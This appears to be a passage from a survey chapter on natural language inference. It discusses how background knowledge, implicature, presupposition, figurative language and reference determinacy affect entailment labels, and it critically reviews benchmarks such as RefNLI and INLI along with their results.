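The dog example comes from Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, and the Alex example from Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*. Anyone who denies that dogs are animals has not understood the word "dog", so an error there is evidence about knowledge of language, while an error about Stockholm is evidence only about knowledge of geography. Fewer people know specialist facts than general ones, so a label that relies on a specialist fact can depend on who the annotators are.

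Expectations are different because they have exceptions. The shop might have free bags that are too flimsy for Alex's groceries. To make the inference strict, $K$ would have to include the claim that people never pay for what they can get free, which is false. Most of the disagreement between the strict standard and the reader's standard is about pairs like this one.

### Supplying the missing word relations

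Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez tried to find out whether small language models mislabel pairs because they lack the first kind of knowledge or fail to use it. They took word relations from ConceptNet, a public network that joins everyday concepts with links such as "is a" and "distinct from". Their program picks out the nouns, verbs and modifiers in both sentences and sorts the links between them into four groups:

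- The word in the hypothesis is more general than the one in the premise, or means the same ("dog" and "animal").
- The two words exclude each other ("dog" and "cat").
- The word in the hypothesis is more specific ("person" and "man").
- The word in the hypothesis has no link to anything in the premise.

If two words have no direct link, the program searches for a concept that connects them, as Sweden connects Stockholm with Europe. The model then labels the sentence pair four times, using a different group of links each time. A decision tree trained on labelled pairs uses these four labels to choose the final one.

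This raised accuracy for most of the six models. Llama 3.1 went from 63.1% to 74.7% on SNLI and from 80.5% to 86.2% on SICK. The medium-sized Phi-3 already scored 87.4% on SNLI and gained only 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance.

The added knowledge may not explain the improvement. On 1,104 diagnostic pairs, Llama 3.2 scored 60.0% unaided, 59.8% with ConceptNet's direct links and 61.5% with the sorted groups in a single prompt. The full method, which used four answers and the tree, scored 63.5%. A majority vote over the four answers did about as well as the unaided model, or worse. The tree was trained on gold labels, so it could correct a model that used one label too often, even if that model made no errors about word meaning.

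ConceptNet can also introduce errors. In Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez's worked example, the program lists a long-sleeved white shirt as a kind of T-shirt. On the diagnostic pairs, the method corrected 13.3% to 26.2% of each model's errors, but it also made 3.0% to 11.5% of the model's correct answers wrong.

### Clinical pairs: knowing the facts and drawing the inference

A model can also have the facts and fail to apply them. To distinguish this failure from missing knowledge, Jullien and colleagues paired each clinical problem with probes, statements about the relevant knowledge that the model had to judge true or false. In their version of the metformin problem, the hypothesis is that the treatment should improve blood sugar control, lower cardiovascular risk and protect the kidneys in the long term, and the official label is contradiction. One probe is the statement that the dose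 is unsafe because severe kidney impairment greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A control probe is the statement that the dose is acceptable.

The test had ten examples of each of four kinds of problem, and six models answered every example ten times under each of two prompts. On average, the models judged 91.8% of the probes correctly but labelled only 25% of the pairs correctly. The table gives the scores of two of the stronger models when prompted to reason step by step.

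| What the problem requires | o3: pairs | o3: probes | Gemini 2.5 Pro: pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a cause from a mere observation | 72% | 100% | 73% | 99% |
| Judging drug, dose and diagnosis together | 0% | 97% | 1% | 100% |
| Weighing evidence against a clinician's opinion | 17% | 98% | 29% | 100% |
| Weighing how serious an event is as well as how likely | 0% | 86% | 11% | 94% |

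Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to use it. The scores are too low for that to be the whole explanation. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so a model that scores 0% is consistently choosing some other label, and there may be a reason for that choice.

In one of the causal problems, 8 of 20 wounds treated with silver sulfadiazine had healed by day 14, and the hypothesis is that the drug speeds up healing. Without an untreated group, nobody can tell whether it does, so the pair is neutral. Jullien and colleagues describe a "neutral" answer to it as correct, yet their template labels such pairs contradictions. The metformin label is doubtful too, since a drug can be dangerous for a patient and still lower her blood sugar. With only ten problems of each kind, one bad label can shift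 a score by ten points. The probes were also easier, because they had only two possible answers and each probe spelled out the fact together with its consequence.

But some of the errors are real. In one example, a patient has a fever, flank pain, painful urination and E. coli in her urine, but her physician suggests a pulled muscle. The hypothesis is that she has a urinary tract infection. In one reply, the model called the hypothesis "reasonable based on objective evidence" but chose contradiction because the physician disagreed. When asked directly, models nearly always agreed that the urine culture confirmed an infection, so the error was a failure to apply a fact they could otherwise get right. The overall scores combine such failures with disputable labels, so they don't show how common these failures are.

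### Answering from memory

The opposite failure is to rely so heavily on background knowledge that the premise no longer matters. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call one form of this attestation bias. A model with this bias tends to answer "entailment" if its training text supports the hypothesis, regardless of the premise. In terms of the three conditions, it gives the label for $P \land K \models H$ on the basis of $K$ alone.

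Researchers tested models on sentence pairs that mention the same two people, places or things and differ only in the phrase that relates them. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it a premise. Then they replaced the relating phrase in the premise with a random one, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail the hypothesis. Almost every "entailment" answer was now wrong, although a manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis.

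The models made this mistake about twice as often when they had labeled the hypothesis true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so McKenna and colleagues attribute the bias to that training. Instructing the models to ignore memorized information made little difference.

A second experiment changed the names but kept the phrases relating them. "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y", or a sentence with real but random names. The label stays the same because the inference doesn't depend on the names, but the models recognised fewer of the true entailments.

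| Share of true entailments recognised | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4% | 66.9% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2% | 50.8% | 58.7% | 52.4% |

When the sentences used real names, the models did worst with common ones. McKenna and colleagues infer that models use names to recall memorized facts, which makes them worse at reasoning about new claims when the names appeared often in their training data. Some of the new sentences were also bizarre, such as one about Helsinki exporting tons of Granny Smith, and the models may have rejected them as implausible, which would still mean judging the content instead of whether one sentence follows from the other.

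The bias can inflate a benchmark score, because true hypotheses often have the label "entailment". For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model can label the pair correctly just by remembering that Google owns YouTube. McKenna and colleagues separated pairs like this from pairs where relying on memory gives the wrong label, and scored the models on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. The gap was smaller on pairs from the first RTE challenge, where PaLM's score fell from 87.1 to 83.4.

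They found a second shortcut, which was to answer "entailment" when the phrase in the hypothesis is more common in ordinary text than the one in the premise. This often works because general words such as "run" are usually more common than specific ones such as "sprint".

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to use the habit. The model writes factual variants of a premise-hypothesis pair, and its answers to them serve as extra evidence about the original pair.

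McKenna and colleagues tested models from 2022 and early 2023. Research since then has mostly looked at syllogisms, where it is easy to vary whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites several studies in which models preferred believable conclusions whether or not they followed. A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, builds a penalty for this into its score. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, it has 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable, and the score is

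$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability sways the answers. If CE is 0, the score equals the accuracy. If CE is 1, the accuracy is divided by about 1.69, so a system gains little from being right mainly about believable arguments.

The 2025 syllogism results showed that the best models can now ignore believability when the task is plainly an exercise in logic, but everyday text has no cue to do so. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could tell what a speaker was implying. In many cases, the models chose the right answer even without seeing the context or the remark, presumably because that answer was more believable.

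### What "some" suggests

Background knowledge includes knowledge of how people talk. If somebody says "Some boys play", listeners usually conclude that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that they all played would normally have said "all". The words don't guarantee this, since the sentence is still true if every boy plays. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger. On the strict standard, the hypotheses "Not all boys play" and "All boys play" are both neutral. For a reader who draws the implicature, the first is an entailment and the second a contradiction.

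Linguists use two tests to tell implicatures from entailments and from presuppositions, which are things that a sentence takes for granted.

| Relation | Premise | Inference | If the premise is negated | Can the speaker take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Theo has a dog | Theo has an animal | Disappears | No |
| Implicature | Some boys play | Not all boys play | Disappears | Yes: "in fact, they all do" |
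| Presupposition | Theo stopped smoking | Theo used to smoke | Survives | Only after a negation: "he didn't stop, because he never smoked" |

Lengthening the premise can therefore change an implicature's label, which never happens with a strict entailment. ImplicatureX, a dataset by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, has 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that weakens or cancels it. In one example, a speaker says "Some places nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do, and then adds "I think they *all* do that now." The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising the implicatures of "some". But models had trouble beating chance on implicatures from real telephone conversations, such as the suggestion in "We're close to the golf course" that the family plays golf near home. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise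 warns that a test using only "some" and "all" may overestimate what a model can do with other scales.

A model's reading of "some" can also depend on how much it reasons before answering. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied only the amount of reasoning for each model. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about what the speaker believed and a three-way question, closer to NLI, about whether "not all" follows from the sentence. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of "not all" readings between the least and the most reasoning.

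| Model | What the speaker believed | What follows from the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −38.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | −5.1 |

Of 40 open models, 30 read "some", "or" or both more literally after thinking, and four moved the other way. DeepSeek-V4 was also an exception, giving more "not all" readings with thinking on. To find where the change happened, Kou and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short at various points and made them answer. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37.2 points more often after 128 tokens of reasoning than with no thinking, but 21.8 points less often after 1,024 tokens. Its reasoning seems to start with the implied meaning and then reject it after checking what the words strictly guarantee.

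In some experiments, however, effort makes people more likely to reject "Some elephants are mammals". Adults who reject the sentence take longer to answer than those who accept it, and fewer reject it under time pressure, although other researchers dispute what these results mean.

As a result, a model can label the same NLI pair an entailment with a short thinking budget and neutral with a long one, without understanding the sentence any better or worse. Thinking doesn't always make models more literal, though. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 22.2 points on presuppositions, 17.5 on indirect answers to questions and 10.7 on figurative language.

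### Does Theo have a wife?

Presuppositions are harder to label when they sit inside a longer sentence. "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" seems to imply that Theo has a wife. According to several formal theories, it presupposes only that he has a wife if he hates sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem and have not settled it. Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, turned it into an NLI test. When the hypothesis is "Theo has a wife", people judge the pair to be an entailment, but under the theories it is neutral.

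They started from 900 such pairs and added variants, for about 8,500 pairs in all. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two encoders trained on MultiNLI, agreed with the human label and disagreed with the theories on every original pair. But the human label for all of these pairs is "entailment", so a model that always gave that answer would have done as well.

Variants that change one detail of the premise are a better test. "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Star Wars again" implies that she has watched it. When Azin and colleagues replaced "Star Wars" with "Titanic" in the premise only, the correct label for "Nadia has watched Star Wars" changed from entailment to neutral. After further training on conditional sentences, all four models in the study labeled fewer than 4% of these altered "again" pairs correctly. They had apparently learned to label the pattern "If ..., never ... again"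 as entailment, largely regardless of the film named. Two of the models, versions of Llama and Gemma, had only about a billion parameters each, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

Some of the human labels are also doubtful. The premise "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" is labeled as entailing "John has a wetsuit", but many readers would say that John has a wetsuit only if he dives. They know that diving is a reason to own a wetsuit, whereas hating sonnets, in Theo's case, is no reason to have a wife. In half of the original pairs, the "if" clause supports the presupposition in this way, and a single annotator checked the variants. On those pairs, a model that answers "neutral" might be more accurate than the label.

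### Taking figures of speech literally

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one item, translated from Punjabi, a boy turns up late and his aunt says sarcastically, "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program." All five models tested took the remark for a warm welcome. In a Hindi item, a teacher tells a pupil that he has conquered a fort by passing an exam. The hypothesis that he captured a real fort is a contradiction if the reader recognises the hyperbole and an entailment if not.

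Singh and colleagues made 57.5% of the NLI items contradictions, partly to catch literal readings. The models labelled 78.8% of the entailments correctly but only 23.1% of the contradictions, and they mislabelled 53.8% of the contradictions as entailments. In a multiple-choice version, 59.1% of the models' wrong answers were the literal reading, compared with 33.3% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

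The best NLI score was 46%, by the 111-billion-parameter Command-A, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every model. Gemma-4-31B scored 43% on the NLI items but 86% on the multiple-choice ones. The models may therefore often recognise the intended meaning when it is written out, yet fail to use it when choosing a label. Language may also account for some of the errors, since the items were in Latin letters and the models did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions in each language's own script (76.5% against 70.6%). Each combination of language and topic had only about ten NLI items, so the finer comparisons are unreliable. The models also had to answer within 128 tokens, too few for the long reasoning that helped with figurative language in Kou and colleagues' experiments.

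A literal reading doesn't always produce the same label. It turns the fort example into an entailment, but it makes "Some boys play" neutral towards "Not all boys play". A single accuracy figure for all implied-meaning examples can hide this difference.

### Four labels instead of three

Havaldar and colleagues argue that NLI should count implications as entailments but mark them as a separate kind. An explicit entailment follows from the words and grammar of the premise, for example by paraphrase. An implied entailment needs a further step, such as reasoning logically, using world knowledge or recognising a figure of speech. Neutral and contradiction keep their usual definitions.

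In one of their examples, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie says "I am too tired."

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| Sophie claims to be too tired | explicit entailment |
| Sophie would prefer not to attend the party | implied entailment |
| The party will take place outside | neutral |
| Sophie is excited to attend the party | contradiction |

Havaldar and colleagues' dataset, INLI, has 40,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. Gemini-Pro wrote them from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. In a sample of 200 pairs, the majority of three annotators agreed with the label for 93.5% of them. Havaldar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell explicit entailments from implied ones and ran it on older datasets. They also trained a separate model on each older dataset and tested it on the entailments in INLI.

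| Dataset | Implied, as a share of its entailments | Implied INLI entailments recognised after training on it | Explicit ones recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MultiNLI | 3.7% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| ANLI | 15.7% | 71.4% | 98.3% |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |

ANLI, whose writers tried to find pairs that would fool existing models, has the highest share of implied entailments, and training on it helped most. The shares in the first column are probably too low. Two annotators checked 80 of the classifier's decisions, half of them "explicit", and agreed with 92%. If the classifier was wrong 8% of the time on each label, the true share for MultiNLI would be about 11%, because the classifier labeled nearly all of that dataset's entailments "explicit". The classifier was trained on social situations, so it may also miss other kinds of unstated steps, such as assuming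 that a speaker is telling the truth.

Large models did only moderately well on the four-way task when given eight solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4o labelled 74.9% of all pairs and 60.8% of the implied entailments correctly. Gemini-Pro, which generated the dataset, scored 77.0% and 62.8%. Only Claude 3 Sonnet scored higher on implied entailments (73.8%) than overall (68.6%). T5-XXL, a much smaller model, reached 92.4% overall and 88.5% on implied entailments after fine-tuning. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

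The success of fine-tuning suggests that part of the difficulty was learning the boundaries between the labels. A model that has learned MultiNLI's "definitely correct" standard for entailment has some reason to label the claim that Sophie would rather stay at home as neutral, because tired people do go to parties. Training on INLI raised T5-XXL's accuracy on the three-label version of that dataset from 77.8% to 90.9%, while its MultiNLI score hardly changed (91.6% before, 91.4% after).

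### Should a test of reasoning exclude knowledge?

McKenna and colleagues think NLI labels should depend only on general language understanding, not on what a model has already learned about the world, so they left out datasets that test such facts. Their example is a company that gives a model its HR rulebook and asks it questions. If the model answers from its training data about other employers, it may confidently describe a rule that this company doesn't have. The linguists who objected to the first RTE challenge in 2005 had a similar concern.

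Hardly any real inference is free of world knowledge, and even the pairs that McKenna and colleagues chose depend on it. To get from "Governor of Texas" to "politician from Texas", a reader has to know how Americans choose their governors, because a colony's governor might be a soldier from overseas. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names, they also had to keep the same type of thing in each place, because "runs" means one thing with an organisation and another with a piece of software. A reader needs to know which kind of thing a name stands for to know what the sentence means. Excluding every pair that depends on such knowledge would leave little more than inferences like the one from "tall and thin" to "tall".

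Havaldar and colleagues add that people convey much of what they mean by implication. When told that Kim read some reviews of a paper and then "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake", most readers infer that the reviews were bad. A model that inferred only that Kim had read them would miss this. But they acknowledge that people from different cultures may not draw the same inferences, so a test that includes implied meaning partly measures whether a model's inferences match those of people with the annotators' background.

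The rulebook case doesn't really support excluding knowledge. If the rules require a fortnight's notice before a holiday, the model has to know how long a fortnight is. The problem is knowledge that determines the answer without the text, which the condition $K \not\models H$ rules out. A test can check for this by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise, as McKenna and colleagues did with their random premises. If the model is combining its knowledge with the text rather than answering from memory, its label will change.

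A tester can also write specialist facts into the premise, much as Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis did with the missing premises of RTE pairs. If the premise says that nobody with an eGFR below 30 should take metformin, a model can't get the pair wrong because it lacks that fact. But the task also becomes easier because the model no longer has to work out which of the many facts it has learned is relevant, which is often the hardest part outside a test. Testing each pair with and without the added fact would show whether a model fails at finding the fact or at drawing the conclusion from it.

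Implicature is harder to isolate, since nobody can write down everything a speaker might be suggesting. Labelling it separately is more realistic, but the four-way scheme does this only for entailments. "Sophie is excited to attend the party" contradicts what Sophie implied, not what she said, but the scheme labels it simply "contradiction". The scheme would need a fifth label, for implied contradictions, to treat contradictions the same way as entailments.

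## Who and what the two texts refer to

"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same sinking. If they describe two different boats, both can be true and the pair is neutral. A reader can understand both sentences and know the relevant geography but still not know which label is right. Bowman and colleagues used this pair to explain a weakness in the datasets that came before SNLI. The pair is a contradiction if we assume that the premise and hypothesis refer to the same people, things and events. This assumption is now called reference determinacy.

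Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ is a boat that sank in the Pacific, and $A(x)$ that $x$ is a boat that sank in the Atlantic. Without the assumption, the sentences amount to

$$\exists x\,P(x) \qquad \exists y\,A(y)$$

and both are true if each ocean has claimed a boat. With the assumption, a single boat has to fit both descriptions:

$$\exists x\,(P(x) \land A(x))$$

No boat can do that, so the pair is a contradiction.

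Entailment can also depend on the assumption that both texts refer to the same thing. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if the city is New York, but the second sentence could also refer to Chicago.

### Why neither rule suits every pair

Bowman and colleagues held that a dataset has to apply one rule to all its pairs, either assuming that both sentences describe the same event or not assuming it, and they saw problems with each rule. If annotators never assume a shared event, the only contradictions left involve broad universal claims. "No boat has ever sunk in the Atlantic" would still contradict "A boat sank in the Atlantic", but most everyday descriptions would be neutral towards each other.

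That slightly overstates the case, because names and dates can also identify what a sentence is about. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) presents a dataset of document pairs on the same topic. Annotators had to judge from the documents whether a claim in one concerned the same thing as the other. They found very few contradictions, and most of those were about facts that don't change with time. In one, a football team joined the NFL when two leagues merged in 1949, according to the premise, but the hypothesis dates the merger to 1950. Contradictions were rare partly for the simpler reason that documents about the same event mostly agree on the facts.

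If annotators always assume that two sentences describe the same event, they must label unrelated sentences as contradictions. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence reports Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court, and in the other the speaker mentions eating a sandwich for lunch. One event cannot be both a judicial appointment and a lunch, so annotators would have to label the pair a contradiction, which few readers would accept.

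SNLI's photo captions made the assumption reasonable. A worker who read "A dog is lying in the grass" could take the dog to be the most prominent thing in the photo, and very likely the only dog, so a caption about a dog running would be false. The assumption can fail when annotators lack that context. SICK's annotators did not know that the sentences came from pictures, and "A woman is carrying a bag" was labeled neutral towards "A woman is not carrying a bag".

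Williams and colleagues doubted that untrained people could understand any written rules about shared reference. Yet MultiNLI's annotators, who had no captions to go by, agreed with each other as often as SNLI's did. This suggests that people readily assume a shared situation when a task puts two sentences side by side. A model trained on their labels may still be unable to tell when that assumption is false.

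### Time, place and speaker

Each pair below is a contradiction if the item in the first column is the same for both sentences, and neutral if it may differ.

| What has to match | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Person | John Doe was born in Ohio | John Doe was born in Texas |
| Time | The bridge is open | The bridge is closed |
| Place | A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people | A man is driving down a lonely road |
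| Speaker | I am an only child | I have two sisters |

The race-car pair is from SNLI, and all five annotators labeled it a contradiction. They must have assumed that both sentences describe the same road, since a man can drive down a lonely road while a race starts somewhere else.

Even people who want to avoid the assumption tend to keep part of it. The *PropSegmEnt* annotators were told to treat both documents as coming from the same area and the same week. Without a convention like this, "The bridge is open" would contradict almost nothing, because a bridge can be open one day and closed the next.

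### RefNLI: claims paired with the wrong evidence

Fact-checking systems often use NLI models, with a claim as the hypothesis and a retrieved passage as the premise. The two may not be about the same thing. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called RefNLI to test how models handle this problem.

Chen and colleagues took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and used a keyword search to find ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. A RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets then labelled every sentence in those passages against the claim. On FEVER claims, it predicted many contradictions even when the sentence came from a page about something else. They sampled pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong page but the model had still predicted "entailment" or "contradiction",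 and labelled them by hand.

They added a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs whose label depends on whether the claim and the evidence share a context, when that is unclear. A pair is neutral only if no way of resolving the references would make the evidence support or contradict the claim.

| Claim | Wikipedia sentence | Label | RoBERTa's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbir Khan directed his first film in 2001 | His first film as a director was "Kambakkht Ishq", which he made in 2009 | ambiguous | contradiction |
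| A large part of Wales is rich in coal | Explorations have recently turned up possible deposits of rare-earth elements | neutral | contradiction |
| "Same Old Love" is a musical work | Ellen DeGeneres's show included a performance of "Same Old Love" | entailment | contradiction |

If "he" is Sabbir Khan, the year in the claim is wrong, but "he" could be another director. The Welsh pair is neutral even if the explorations took place in Wales, because coal is not a rare-earth element. Under the guidelines, a surname alone makes a pair ambiguous unless the evidence shows whose it is. If the evidence gives a date and the claim doesn't, annotators should assume that the claim dates from soon after the event.

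Of the 1,143 pairs, 905 were neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. Three of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 102 pairs, with high agreement (Fleiss's kappa 0.83).

Chen and colleagues then trained T5-large, a fairly small language model, on five NLI datasets, separately and together. They also gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra eight solved examples in a prompt.

| Model | Contradictions it found | "Contradiction" answers that were right | Neutral pairs it labelled neutral |
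|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on SNLI | 93.9% | 8.4% | 22.0% |
| T5 trained on MultiNLI | 93.9% | 10.9% | 42.2% |
| T5 trained on ANLI | 90.9% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| T5 trained on all five | 92.4% | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 59.1% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

The T5 model trained on all five datasets found 61 of the 66 contradictions but also mislabeled about 326 other pairs as contradictions. Its "entailment" answers were right 26% of the time, compared with 57% for Gemini. The model trained only on SNLI labeled nearly three-quarters of the pairs contradictions, as one might expect if it had learned from captions that mismatched descriptions must conflict. Training on ANLI, whose annotators were arguably the least bound by the assumption, gave better results. Chen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the datasets differ in many other ways.

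These error rates do not describe ordinary text. Every pair is in the benchmark because an NLI model had already answered "entailment" or "contradiction", so that model could have been right on at most 103 of the 1,143 pairs, or 9%. T5 had similar training and probably shares many of its mistakes. True contradictions are also rare in RefNLI, which lowers the share of "contradiction" answers that are right. If $c$ is the proportion of pairs that are contradictions, $r$ the proportion of those that a model finds and $f$ the proportion of other pairs that it wrongly calls contradictions, that share is

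$$\frac{r\,c}{r\,c + f\,(1-c)}$$

For T5 trained on all five datasets, $r$ is 0.92 and $f$ is about 0.35, and 16% of its "contradiction" answers are right. If a third of the pairs were contradictions, as in SNLI, the same $r$ and $f$ would raise that share to 57%.

The scores also seem to leave out the ambiguous pairs, since the percentages imply 1,008 answers from each model, exactly the size of the benchmark without those pairs. Nearly all the false contradictions in the table are therefore on pairs like the Welsh one, where the evidence is irrelevant however one reads it. Calling such evidence a contradiction is a serious fault in a fact-checker, but it differs from assuming that two boats are one, a mistake the scores don't measure.

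### Filtering the training data

Chen and colleagues tried to weaken the habit by removing training pairs that were probably contradictions or entailments only because annotators had assumed a shared context. They used word overlap as a rough guide. If $W_p$ and $W_h$ are the sets of words in the premise and hypothesis, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|W_p \cap W_h|}{|W_p \cup W_h|}$$

They dropped every entailment and contradiction with a $J$ of 0.15 or less and rebalanced the labels. The filtered T5 model labelled 69.1% of the neutral pairs correctly, up from 53.9%. When it answered "contradiction", it was right 20.3% of the time, up from 15.8%, but it found 56 of the 66 contradictions, down from 61.

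The race-car pair shares only the word "a" out of 17 distinct words, so $J$ is about 0.06 and the filter removes it. The boat sentences share six of eight words, so $J$ is 0.75 and the filter would keep them, though they are the standard example of the problem. The filter also keeps only neutral pairs at the lowest levels of overlap, so a model could do better on RefNLI by learning that sentences with few words in common are neutral. This new shortcut has little to do with working out what the sentences refer to.

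### Shared reference and annotators' votes

Unclear reference could also be one reason annotators disagree. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 500 SNLI pairs and 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 crowdworkers relabelled each pair without being told to assume a shared context. The researchers judged the reference ambiguous in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs. The majority label was neutral more often on these pairs than on the rest.

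Their evidence that ambiguity increases disagreement is less convincing. They correlated the numbers of votes for two labels across pairs and took a correlation of −1 to mean perfect agreement on the distinction between them. For contradiction and neutral in SNLI, the correlation was −0.61 when reference was ambiguous and −0.23 when it was clear. By that measure, people agreed more on the ambiguous pairs, the opposite of what they conclude.

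Correlation is probably a poor measure of disagreement here. Suppose one pair gets 60 votes for contradiction and 40 for neutral, and another gets the reverse. The correlation between the two labels' vote counts is −1, even though people disagree about both pairs. The −0.61 may mean that ambiguous pairs divide annotators between these two labels, as Chen and colleagues believe, but measuring disagreement within each pair would test this better.

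### Checking claims against other people's texts

Whether we can assume that two texts refer to the same people and events depends on where the texts come from. The assumption is safe when checking a summary against the article it summarises, and similarly safe when grading an answer against a reference answer. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used an NLI model to decide whether a chatbot's answer matched a reference answer, and placed the question before each of the two answers. If the reference answer is just "yes", the question shows what it refers to, such as whether two directors had the same nationality. The model's verdicts matched those of human graders on 83.6% of 3,000 answers, the same rate as GPT-4o. Balamurali and Cheng did not report results without the question, so we don't know how much including it helped.

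A system that checks a chatbot's statement against web pages has no guarantee that both refer to the same person or thing. If it mistakes one John Doe for another, it may report a true statement as a hallucination, or support a false one with evidence about the wrong man. *MisleadQA* (2026) describes such passages as true but out of scope, for example because they concern a similar entity or a different year, and notes that most research on misleading evidence has looked at false passages.

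Comparing a fact with more passages makes a false contradiction more likely. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) tested one system that compared each Wikipedia fact with 20 passages and flagged it if any passage seemed to contradict it. If a model wrongly labels 1% of passages as contradictions and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of the facts that no passage contradicts.

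All the systems the researchers tested, which used GPT-4o, o3-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, often confused different things that share a name. The researchers' own system, CLAIRE, has a step for telling such things apart, but it still compared facts from different periods and sometimes ignored whose opinion a sentence reported. For example, "Alice believes Earth is flat" is compatible with "Bob believes Earth is round" because the sentences describe different people's beliefs. When the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 random facts from Wikipedia, it flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23. Mistaken reference may not explain all 21 unconfirmed flags, because CLAIRE also made mistakes with rounded numbers and translated titles.

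Clearer instructions help to some extent. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a fact-checking prompt with a strict rule, illustrated by three worked examples, to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", if the evidence doesn't mention it. Without the rule, a model tends to label such claims "refuted". In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), models searched privacy policies for contradictions. One model flagged a policy for naming WhatsApp's Irish company as the provider for European users but sending privacy questions to the American one. When the prompt defined a contradiction, the share of flagged pairs that were real contradictions rose from 17.1% to 25.0% for Gemini and from 9.1% to 26.3% for GPT, which still left about three in four as false alarms.

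### Newer models

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent equivalent of RefNLI in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*. They took 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims checked by journalists, and replaced their evidence with passages that annotators had written for other claims on related topics. A careful system should nearly always decline to give a verdict. Two Qwen 3.5 models still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, whether working alone or in a procedure where several model roles propose and audit the evidence.

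Not all of these are errors, because a passage may bear on the claim or the model may have learned the answer in training. The rate is not comparable with RefNLI's, because an earlier model's mistakes determined which pairs RefNLI included. But it suggests that current open models usually detect when none of the evidence is about the claim.

Models can also be too cautious. When the proper evidence was included, the larger Qwen model answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, though that was the right verdict for only 45. It got 156 claims right, while the smaller model, which gave that answer less often, got 186 right. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports the opposite tendency on AVeriTeC, where models chose "refutes" too often. Neither result separates errors about reference from other errors.

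### Explaining a contradiction away

Sometimes one more sentence is enough to remove a contradiction. "Cassie hates coffee" seems to conflict with "She buys coffee every day", until one learns that Cassie's job includes buying coffee for her coworkers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, turned this into a test. Given a premise $p$ and a hypothesis $h$ that a judge model labels a contradiction, another model has to write an explanation $e$ that meets two conditions:

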